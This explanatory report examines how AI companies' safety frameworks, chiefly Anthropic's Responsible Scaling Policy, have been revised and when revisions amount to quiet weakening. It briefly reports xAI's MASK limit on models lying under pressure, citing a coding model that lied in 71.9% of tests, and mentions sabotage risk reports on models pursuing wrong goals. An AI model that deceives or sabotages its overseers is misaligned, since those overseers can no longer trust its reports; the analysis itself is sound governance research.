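# Preventing quiet weakening when safety thresholds and commitments are revised

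## What is quiet weakening, and how does it differ from a justified revision?

Much of safety regulation relies on thresholds, which are stated levels at which a duty begins or a permission ends. A threshold can be set in grams of a pollutant per kilometre driven, the amount of evidence that a drug works, or the computing power used to train an AI system. A commitment is a public promise to act in a stated way, whether or not any law enforces it. Companies that build the most capable AI systems combine the two in a safety framework, a published document that states which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, describes its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model becomes able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company commits to introducing stricter protection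 against misuse and theft.

Whether a revision strengthens or weakens a safety limit depends on the baseline, the earlier version it is compared with. If an authority loosens a limit by 5% in each of five revisions, each change looks trivial beside the previous version, but the fifth leaves the limit about 28% looser than the original. Zhu (2026) makes a related point about audits of AI companies in *Silent Revision*: an auditor who works only from the current text includes every unnoticed change in the baseline.

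A quiet weakening is a revision that lowers protection without its makers plainly disclosing the change, its direction or its reason. In an open weakening, the makers announce that they are lowering protection and explain why. A quiet weakening need not be secret, since the new text is usually online and a patient reader could compare it with the old one. The term also doesn't imply bad faith, because Zhu looks only at what the public record discloses and infers nothing about motive. In one of his examples, version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for AI research and development at "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates" and gives no figure. The company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels but did not mention that this threshold had become vaguer.

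A changelog, a published list of what changed between versions, helps if its entries are specific. A redline, a copy of the document that marks every insertion and deletion, is complete but doesn't show which edits matter or whether they weaken or strengthen a commitment. Vague entries are the more common problem. In Zhu's count, which relied heavily on language models for the coding, companies failed to clearly identify weakenings more often than strengthenings, and almost all of that gap came from announcements that named the subject of a change but not its direction.

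### Why limits have to move

A limit that nobody could revise would soon be a bad one, partly because the tests behind it can become uninformative. Anthropic found that its models had come to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the tests could no longer show whether risks were low or high. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

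New evidence can also show that an early threshold was too strict or too loose. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, treated a model's ability to copy itself and keep running on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company chose that trigger partly to have some threshold while it worked out what the threats were. By October 2024 it no longer believed that such abilities, at the level first chosen, called for those safeguards. In March 2025 it tightened the policy by adding a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

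Outsiders see both quiet weakening and justified revision as an edited document. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that adaptation and weakening are hard to tell apart without a changelog.

### Five ways to lower protection

The most visible way to loosen a limit is to change the number, for example by raising a permitted 50 milligrams to 80. Deleting a number, as Google DeepMind did with its factor of two, also loosens a limit, but nobody can calculate by how much.

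Protection can also fall while the numerical threshold stays the same, if the definition or scope, the test method, the deadline, or the consequence of a breach changes. Anthropic's changelog has an example of each and gives the company's reasons, so these changes were made openly. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the scope of the security standard that protects its more dangerous models against theft. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the revised version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk.

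The other three changes came in October 2024. The company replaced fixed testing rules, including a sixfold safety buffer, with a general requirement to match the effort a real adversary would make, because fixed methods go out of date. It extended the interval between full assessments from three months of accumulated post-training improvements to six, having found that the shorter interval pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. It also decided that a model reaching the self-copying threshold would lead to further evaluation and faster preparations, instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. Replacing "will" with "may" in a sentence about failed tests similarly makes a required response optional.

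### A fixed limit and a changed test

Suppose an AI company releases a model only if its safeguards fail on at most 1% of harmful requests. Its testers write 1,000 such requests and try each one ten times, in slightly different words. A request counts as a failure if any of the ten attempts gets the harmful answer. The company then keeps the 1% limit but revises the test so that its testers try each request only once.

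Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, the same for every request, and assume that attempts are independent. Under the old test a request fails with probability

$$1-(1-p)^{10},$$

which stays within 1% only if *p* is at most about 0.1%. Under the new test *p* itself may be as high as 1%. The company can now release a model whose safeguards fail ten times as often per attempt.

Suppose 10,000 people with bad intentions each try ten times. With the weakest safeguards that would have passed the old test, about 100 of them succeed. With the weakest safeguards that pass the new test, each person's chance of succeeding is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, and about 956 succeed.

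The company could truthfully write that its limit on harmful answers remains 1% and describe the change in its changelog as "simplified the testing procedure." A redline would show "ten" replaced by "one", but readers would still have to calculate the effect themselves.

But the same edit could be sound if the company had meanwhile begun to close every account after its first blocked request, and people could not simply open new ones. Testing one attempt per person would then be realistic, and about 100 people in 10,000 would succeed, as before. The edited sentence doesn't state whether people can retry, so readers can't tell from it alone whether the revision weakens anything.

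### Telling learning from erosion

The text of a revision often doesn't show whether it is justified, so one also has to look at the circumstances, including whether there is new evidence. In the invented case, data on how often blocked users try again would count as new evidence. The expense of running ten attempts would not, because the company knew about it from the start. Anthropic's longer assessment interval falls somewhere in between, because its experience with the three-month cycle gave it new information about the quality of its testing but not about the danger.

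Whether a change was proposed before or after the limit began to bind, meaning that someone had to act differently because of it, can help distinguish quiet weakening from a justified revision. People who propose loosening a limit well before it binds do not yet know what they stand to gain. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, the same month it first activated that level of safeguards. Such timing is only a warning sign, because people study a limit hardest when they are about to have to meet it, and honest corrections will cluster then too.

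It can also be unclear when a limit began to apply. One of Anthropic's thresholds is met when AI dramatically speeds up AI research, which the company defines roughly as doubling the pace of progress. It revised the definition in April 2026 and again on 8 July, when it specified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the research organisation METR agreed with the company's next risk report that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from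 future models and its overall rate of progress. If METR's suspicion is right, the July edit came very late. But Anthropic still declared the threshold met four months after narrowing the wording, which counts against reading the edit as an attempt to avoid the threshold.

Relaxing a limit should require the same standard of evidence as tightening it, so if one suggestive study is too little to justify a stricter rule, it is also too little to justify a looser one. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. When it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it treated that doubt as enough reason to apply the stronger safeguards. In February 2026, it listed the same ambiguity among its reasons for restructuring the whole policy and giving up promises that it would have had to keep alone. This time the ambiguity mattered because unclear results had made it harder to persuade other companies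 and governments to act.

The last test is whether anything replaces what the revision removed. In that restructuring, Anthropic introduced regular risk reports, external review of some of them by people who neither work for the company nor depend on its approval, and a public roadmap of safety goals. These are mostly forms of disclosure, whereas the old promise was to exercise restraint, and readers who doubt that disclosure lowers the risk will not accept them as a replacement. Anthropic also promises to "strive to avoid" making a roadmap goal less ambitious simply because it has been unable to achieve it.

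### Promises that become expensive

Competition strains a company's promise to stop at some future safety threshold because the benefits come before the sacrifice. The company gains benefits such as public trust as soon as it makes the promise, but it gives up little unless the threshold is reached.

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates it with a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build houses there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams and levees. But everyone can see that once the houses are built, protecting them will be the best choice, so people build and the government pays. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, society gains by letting everyone copy it, but if a government always allowed this, there would be fewer inventions.

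Their two-period model shows what goes wrong. Let *S* be society's welfare, π₂ the policy in the second period, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ what people do in each period. The functions *X*₁ and *X*₂ give those choices, and *X*₁ depends on the policy that people expect. A government that decides afresh in the second period takes *x*₁ as given and chooses the policy for which

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}=0.$$

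The plan that is best from the outset satisfies a longer condition:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right]=0.$$

The added term is the effect of the expected policy on what people did earlier. By the second period people have already acted, so a government that does whatever is best from then on ignores this effect. Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness is not the cause, because such a government takes the whole future into account.

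A company's safety promise fits this pattern well. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy required Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without such safeguards. Anthropic had hoped the policy would push its own staff to build safeguards and encourage rivals to follow. It reports that both happened, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopting broadly similar frameworks within months. Those effects correspond to the added term. By February 2026 they had already occurred, and Anthropic had concluded that the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one developer to put in place alone.

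The company dropped the unilateral promise, by its own account before reaching those levels. It also said it had rejected the alternative of defining the later safeguards so loosely that compliance would be easy, which would have been a clear case of quiet weakening. The company was open about its main change, but Zhu found smaller removals in the same revision that the announcement never identified.

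The parallel with governments is limited because Kydland and Prescott's policymaker wants what society wants, whereas a company has shareholders and rivals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to those that put speed first, and finds little evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work in the long term. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further, claiming that without outside enforcement a company cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards, even when it sincerely means to. (*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which discusses promises between states, defines a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe.) The claim about companies seems slightly too strong, since a company that expects to make more promises has some reason to keep this one, though that reason may not outweigh a large loss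 of business.

The remedy in the flood-plain example is a law against building there. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that such rules work because they make policymakers' announcements credible. The nearest equivalent for a safety limit is a non-regression rule, which forbids replacing a standard with a weaker one. But the flood-plain argument depends on the government knowing where the water will go. People who set limits on a new technology often know much less about the hazard, and a rule strict enough to prevent all quiet weakening would also prevent them from relaxing a limit that turned out to be needlessly severe.

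### Four settings

Institutions strike this balance in different ways. AI companies revise their own frameworks. The European Commission can change certain technical limits by delegated act, a measure that amends or supplements non-essential parts of a law. One such limit is the amount of computing power at which extra duties normally begin under the EU's AI Act. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out much of what it expects from drug makers in guidance, which describes the agency's current thinking but does not legally bind the agency or companies. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) makes emissions standards through notice and comment, in which it publishes a draft rule, takes public comments and answers the significant ones before the rule is final.

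In each setting, one organisation both proposes and approves the change, so any outside check has to come from those who can object or from a duty to give reasons. Anthropic represents the AI companies in the table. Its Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust is an oversight body separate from the board.

| Setting | Who proposes | Who approves | Who can object | Are reasons compulsory? |
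|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety framework (Anthropic) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Nobody outside the company has a formal veto | The company's own policy requires a record of differences; California law requires a published justification for material changes |
| EU technical limit | European Commission | European Commission, by delegated act | European Parliament or Council, either of which can block the act | Yes; EU legal acts must state their reasons |
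| FDA guidance | FDA | FDA | Anyone can comment; nobody has a veto | No general duty to answer comments |
| US emissions standard | EPA | EPA | Anyone can comment; affected parties can sue | Yes; the agency must explain the rule and answer significant comments |

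## How have AI companies' safety frameworks changed since 2023?

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and GovAI counts eleven other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times, most recently in July 2026, and keeps the old versions online, so its history is the easiest to trace. The table lists the main changes, most of them from the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic doesn't label its changes as weaker or stronger. The table classifies each change relative to the previous version, and some of these classifications are debatable.

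| Version | Weaker | Stronger | Different or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Six months between full assessments instead of three; self-copying threshold becomes a checkpoint; sixfold buffer removed | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI development; internal reports on capabilities and safeguards | Company must argue that a model is far from a threshold, instead of running fixed tests |
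| 2.1 (March 2025) | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | AI research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | More insiders excluded from the security standard | | |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Promise to hold back dangerous models dropped; lower AI research threshold removed; security against states becomes a recommendation | Risk Reports, a public roadmap, external review in some cases | Risk categories redrawn |
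| 3.1 (April 2026) | | | AI research threshold redefined |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | | Oversight trust can request external review and approves the reviewers | |
| 3.3 (May 2026) | | | Threshold for novel weapons reworded |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Fewer staff see unredacted Risk Reports; steady progress no longer counts as acceleration | Company must disclose that it has redacted something | Reports may describe the position up to 30 days earlier |

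### Rules that moved after Anthropic missed them

Along with version 2.0, Anthropic published a review of its compliance with version 1.0 and admitted four lapses. It finished its latest tests three days after the three-month interval ended. It replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without amending the policy, although on one reading the policy required an amendment. Some of its tests did not use basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, such as letting it reason step by step. In one field, its tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer.

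Version 2.0 then relaxed three of these four rules. Anthropic doubled the interval, stopped naming its tests in advance and removed the buffer. It kept the expectation for the missing techniques and started tracking the gaps.

When a company extends a deadline soon after missing it, it looks like the company is weakening its commitment. A three-day delay does little to justify adding three months, since a short grace period would have covered it. Anthropic's better argument is that rushed tests were poor tests. It also kept its other trigger for a full assessment, a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). Anthropic weakened the limit openly, because it published the lapses and the changes together, where readers could connect them.

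The new requirement to argue that a model is far from a threshold is harder to classify as a strengthening or a weakening. A fixed list of tests can miss a danger that nobody thought of, and Anthropic's most accurate tests were changing too often for its board to approve each one. But an outsider can check whether a company ran a listed test, whereas how strong an argument seems depends on who judges it, and at Anthropic the judges were the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

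### Eight days before a release

In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's promise to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it had built a model at the level below. Anthropic argued that thresholds don't come in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The old promise was meant to ensure that the next limit would exist before anyone reached it, but the new one doesn't ensure this because a review can end without setting a new limit.

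Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework took effect on 14 May 2025. It changed a footnote so that the security standard for dangerous models required protection against theft by fewer kinds of insider. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. The company could hardly have rebuilt its defences against its own staff in eight days, so the edit probably brought the standard into line with the security Anthropic already had.

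Anthropic's argument about the small number of employees involved may still be right, especially if the main danger is that thousands of users will get around a model's safeguards. But in October 2024, when no model was waiting to be released, Anthropic clarified which attackers the standard covered, and it could have made the same argument then.

### What the 2026 rewrite removed

Anthropic explained at length the biggest change in version 3.0, which ended its promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. GovAI points out that the promise had never been absolute, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. Anthropic's default used to be strong future safeguards, which it could relax if rivals had none. Its default is now weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it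 has a clear lead.

Anthropic turned several other future safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, including security good enough to stop states from stealing a model. It also stopped specifying safeguards two capability levels ahead, and removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks without explaining why. It didn't lower any existing safeguard, and promised to keep its current protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals did.

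A less visible change concerned Anthropic's threshold for models that could do all the work of one of its entry-level researchers. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to develop an affirmative case, a document that identified the main risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explained how the company had dealt with them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

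Two weeks later, in version 3.0, Anthropic dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one, for models that dramatically speed up AI progress. In its announcement, the company discussed how ambiguous its thresholds had become but did not mention removing this one. This change comes closer to quiet weakening than any other in the policy's history, because Anthropic removed the limit just as it was finding it hard to show that its models were still below it.

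Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. The Risk Reports introduced in version 3.0 continue that practice, so the company still has to publish an analysis, but it no longer has to show that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has defended the softer approach by saying that the old one put pressure on people inside the company. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes him as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. The pressure is a real problem, since a threshold that could halt the business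 gives everyone who assesses the model a reason to find that it falls short. But an outside assessor would also relieve the pressure, and the company could then have kept a threshold that could halt its business.

### GovAI's more favourable reading

GovAI's researchers at first reacted badly to version 3.0, but became more positive after studying it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise to pause and honoured it, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and later used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and add other measures. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company won't follow.

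They also value the new documents. The roadmap sets out near-term goals in some detail, whereas the old policy named high safety levels without defining them. Risk Reports cover models the company uses only internally and explain why it decided to go ahead. According to GovAI, no other leading AI company did this in a structured way.

They have almost as many worries about the change. Because Anthropic had publicly promised to pause, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have hurt its reputation more. An actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and they doubt that a report admitting high risk would cause the same reaction. Other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing anything in return. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

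Anthropic had choices beyond these three options. GovAI itself suggests that the company could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required the board's approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Neither would have burdened the company much or depended on rivals. Honesty therefore justifies announcing that Anthropic had dropped the pause promise, but it doesn't establish how much the company needed to remove.

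### Four more revisions by July

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in the following months, and the threshold for AI research changed most. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set that threshold at the point where one model could achieve in a year what had taken two years at the 2018 to 2024 pace of AI progress. Readers asked whether this meant doubling researchers' productivity or the pace of progress, and Anthropic said it meant the pace of progress.

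The distinction matters because progress in AI compounds. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Over two normal years, it grows 81-fold (9 × 9). Under Anthropic's definition, progress has doubled only if effective compute grows about 81-fold in one year. Growth of 18-fold in a year would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate of progress, even though 18 is twice 9.

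By version 3.4, Anthropic had replaced the fixed period from 2018 to 2024 with two baselines: the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to speed up further. These requirements make the threshold harder to reach, but two other provisions make it easier. Anthropic can act on a doubling it expects but hasn't yet observed, and a model also crosses the threshold if it could replace the company's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost.

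Nobody can tell from the text alone whether the threshold ended up higher or lower. Anthropic said on its website that the April updates did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledges "some substantive changes" to this threshold.

The May revision of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is similarly mixed. Version 3.0's threshold applied to models that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team of experts. The new wording requires a model that can stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit, which makes the threshold harder for a model to reach. But the threshold now covers weapons that could do damage comparable to the COVID-19 pandemic, rather than only far more destructive ones. In its changelog, Anthropic says the edit will "better track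 the threat model of concern", without mentioning that one part became stricter and another looser. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the new threshold.

Anthropic's July revision narrowed guaranteed access to unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 people. The company cited its growth and the need to protect sensitive information. The change also affects outside scrutiny, because Anthropic relies on informed employees to object if the public version hides too much.

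### What outside reviewers found in the Risk Reports

How well the Risk Reports make up for the lost promise depends on what they reveal. In the first one, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. When METR (2026) published the review in May, it expected Anthropic to amend the public report and had already prepared an updated review that accounted for the planned changes.

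Anthropic's August report estimated that AI progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two, which would be below the threshold. METR had access to the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, according to Zinner. In the example above, that would mean growth of about 76-fold in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two. The gap is so small that the choice of baseline can decide whether the threshold has been crossed. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not been crossed by mid-July.

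Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Under the policy, Anthropic must seek an external review only if a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and is heavily redacted, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not asked for a review of the August report.

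The roadmap has a better record so far. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal to build an automated system that finds ways round the company's safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme. Anthropic reported reaching this goal in October 2026, ahead of the January 2027 target. It had met two other goals by April, although one only required launching some research projects.

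In November Anthropic declared that it had met the AI research threshold. Under its policy, this could oblige it to delay developing or releasing models only if it had clear evidence that no rival was close behind, or strong evidence that every rival with such a model had strong safety measures that Anthropic did not yet match. On 30 November it nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay in which Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause, describes the company's measures as voluntary. Unlike the pause that Anthropic had once promised before withdrawing the commitment, this one has no condition in the policy that the company must meet before it resumes.

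### Twelve frameworks on one scale

Leading AI companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies that had done so. Six others that made the promise, including Mistral AI, had not. The researchers adapted 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework from 0 to 100% on every criterion. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

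The median framework scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The scale is demanding because these industries developed their practices over decades, while AI companies have had only a few years. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, which is a more telling figure because at least one company has already put each of those provisions in writing.

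Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on searching for dangers that nobody has yet listed. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included a dedicated team effort to find new categories of risk, but the version in the study had no equivalent. OpenAI also left a change out of the changelog for its 2025 revision.

The scores rate only the written frameworks, so a company could score well while ignoring its own rules, or badly despite careful practice. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21%, but they note that AI Lab Watch, a project that looks at more than the frameworks, gave it 5%. They also checked only whether a framework contains a process, so a company could earn credit for defining a threshold that was far too high. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. The Anthropic score is for version 2.2, before the rewrite.

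### From "will" to "may"

Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks while the study was under way, which let Stelling and colleagues compare versions. Google DeepMind moved from version 2.0 to 3.0, and xAI from a draft of February 2025 to a final version in August. The main changes in wording, besides Google DeepMind's removal of the figure "2x", were these:

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
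|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The safety case, the written argument that a model is safe, "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind | Names three councils that oversee decisions | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind | Lists the evidence for monitoring released models, such as attempts at misuse | "Post-market monitoring" |
| Google DeepMind | Two thresholds for cyberattacks, with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition |
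| xAI | Commits to having outside teams test its safeguards | "May" give outside teams unredacted documents |
| xAI | Would notify law enforcement "immediately" | "May notify" |

These edits remove outsiders' means of showing that a company has broken a commitment, though none of them measurably raises the level of danger permitted. If a company says that it will update a safety case, an outsider can later ask to see the update, but if it says only that it may, no update is owed. Removing the councils' names has a similar effect, because outsiders can't ask an unnamed body what it decided.

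Some of these changes may have innocent explanations. The councils could have been reorganised, and a company can simplify its public text while tightening its internal rules. Google DeepMind's framework also had strengths, and was the only one in the study to cover all four risk areas that Stelling and colleagues looked for, including harmful manipulation of people. But neither company clearly justified the changes, and Stelling and colleagues contrast this with the long public explanation that accompanied Anthropic's version 3.0.

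For xAI the baseline is also in dispute, because the February text was a draft. Gallagher writes that it consisted largely of placeholders, and replacing a draft doesn't break a promise in the way that abandoning a final policy does. But it is hard to excuse the removal of the cyberattack thresholds on those grounds. The draft set specific capability thresholds, including some for cyberattacks. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose results exceeded the cyber thresholds, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them.

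Stelling and colleagues could compare only the frameworks that changed during their study. These came from two companies over a few months, too small a sample to show where the industry was heading.

### xAI's limit on lying

The final xAI framework did include one clear limit, that the company would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK. MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when someone pressures it to lie. A week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that had scored 71.9%.

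xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. It had kept the number but narrowed its scope, without editing the framework. The explanation has some merit, since a test built around conversation may be a poor measure of how a model writes code. But the limit was meant to guard against losing control of AI systems, and Gallagher argues that this risk is, if anything, greater with coding models, which often act for long periods without supervision. If coding models warranted an exception, xAI could have written one into the framework a week earlier, when it chose the limit.

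xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which met the limit with a score of 49%. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but evidently means the rate of lying, since she places it just below the limit.) We can't tell from the score whether xAI made the model more honest to meet the limit or would have reached 49% anyway. A model can lie in almost half of these tests and still qualify, so the limit was lenient even when xAI applied it.

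Gallagher, who works for the Midas Project, a group that campaigns for AI companies to keep their promises, describes two similar disputes from February 2026. In one, OpenAI classified its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity. On a plain reading of the Preparedness Framework, this called for safeguards against the model acting on its own goals. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. It acknowledged that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside critics, Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear.

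The other dispute concerned Google, which promises in its framework to run new safety tests after "a material increase in performance". Deep Think, an updated mode of Gemini 3, scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its tests of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, and later added that it had run further tests before the launch. A redline would not have shown any of these three cases, because the companies reinterpreted a rule without changing its text.

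### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for much stricter control of AI, publishes a regular AI Safety Index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes the July 2026 edition. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mostly on public documents, and also on a survey that five of the companies completed. Anthropic received the best grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

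The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts" and concluded that it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. If they are right, GovAI had some reason to fear in the spring that others would follow Anthropic's example, although the finding doesn't show who influenced whom.

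Axios notes that the panel that graded the companies consists of prominent researchers and advocates who share serious concerns about advanced AI, such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. A panel with different views might have given higher grades, especially for existential safety, where the industry did worst. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models for others to adapt, because customers then choose many of the safety controls.

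This objection is weaker against the finding about pause commitments, because anyone can compare two versions of a document, whatever they think about the dangers of AI. The finding is plainly correct for Anthropic, as the company itself says. It is harder to judge how much protection was lost. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks already hedged their pause commitments with phrases such as "as appropriate", and Anthropic's had its escape clause. The reviewers and GovAI agree that Anthropic withdrew its promise, and disagree mainly about how much it had been worth.

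## What do the companies' own revision procedures require, and what have they revealed?

Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause because it had always kept the power to rewrite the policy containing that promise. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company had always warned in the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. The employee admits that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". The protection such a promise offers depends partly on what the company must do before changing it.

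### Changing the rules at Anthropic

Anthropic sets out its whole procedure for revising its Responsible Scaling Policy in three sentences near the end of version 3.4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust before deciding whether to approve it. Anthropic publishes the new text on or before the day it takes effect and records the differences from the previous version in a changelog.

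Anthropic doesn't have to tell outsiders about a change before it takes effect or invite comments, and nobody outside the company can veto the new text. It must record what changed, but not why or whether the change made the commitments stronger or weaker. It promises to keep the current version online but not earlier ones, so the archive of old versions that makes comparison easy is voluntary.

The Trust has more power over some individual decisions than over the rules. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that its models add little to the danger other companies already pose, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. But the board could delete that requirement after merely consulting the Trust.

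In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls flexibility the fundamental design principle of the 2026 rewrite. Flexibility lets a company fix a flawed rule within days of finding the flaw. Readers of version 3.0 noticed that the AI research threshold was ambiguous, and Anthropic issued a clearer definition 37 days after the original took effect. If Anthropic had published a draft first, the same readers could have pointed out the problem before the definition took effect. It could keep the quick procedure for most edits and give advance notice only of those that lower protection.

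### OpenAI's two sets of rules

OpenAI began with a more demanding internal procedure. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) required a team that wanted to change the framework to submit the new wording with a summary of the evidence for and against it. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff, assessed the case and passed it to the company's leadership for a decision, which the board could reverse.

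OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps this chain but no longer calls for a written case that includes the contrary evidence, or for the leadership to consult the board when choosing the group's members. Both versions let the leadership decide without the group, and neither commits OpenAI to telling the public what it has changed. OpenAI therefore included the changelog in the 2025 edition voluntarily.

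OpenAI has since added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The new document has stricter disclosure rules.

| | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified | Safety Advisory Group or any of several senior executives |
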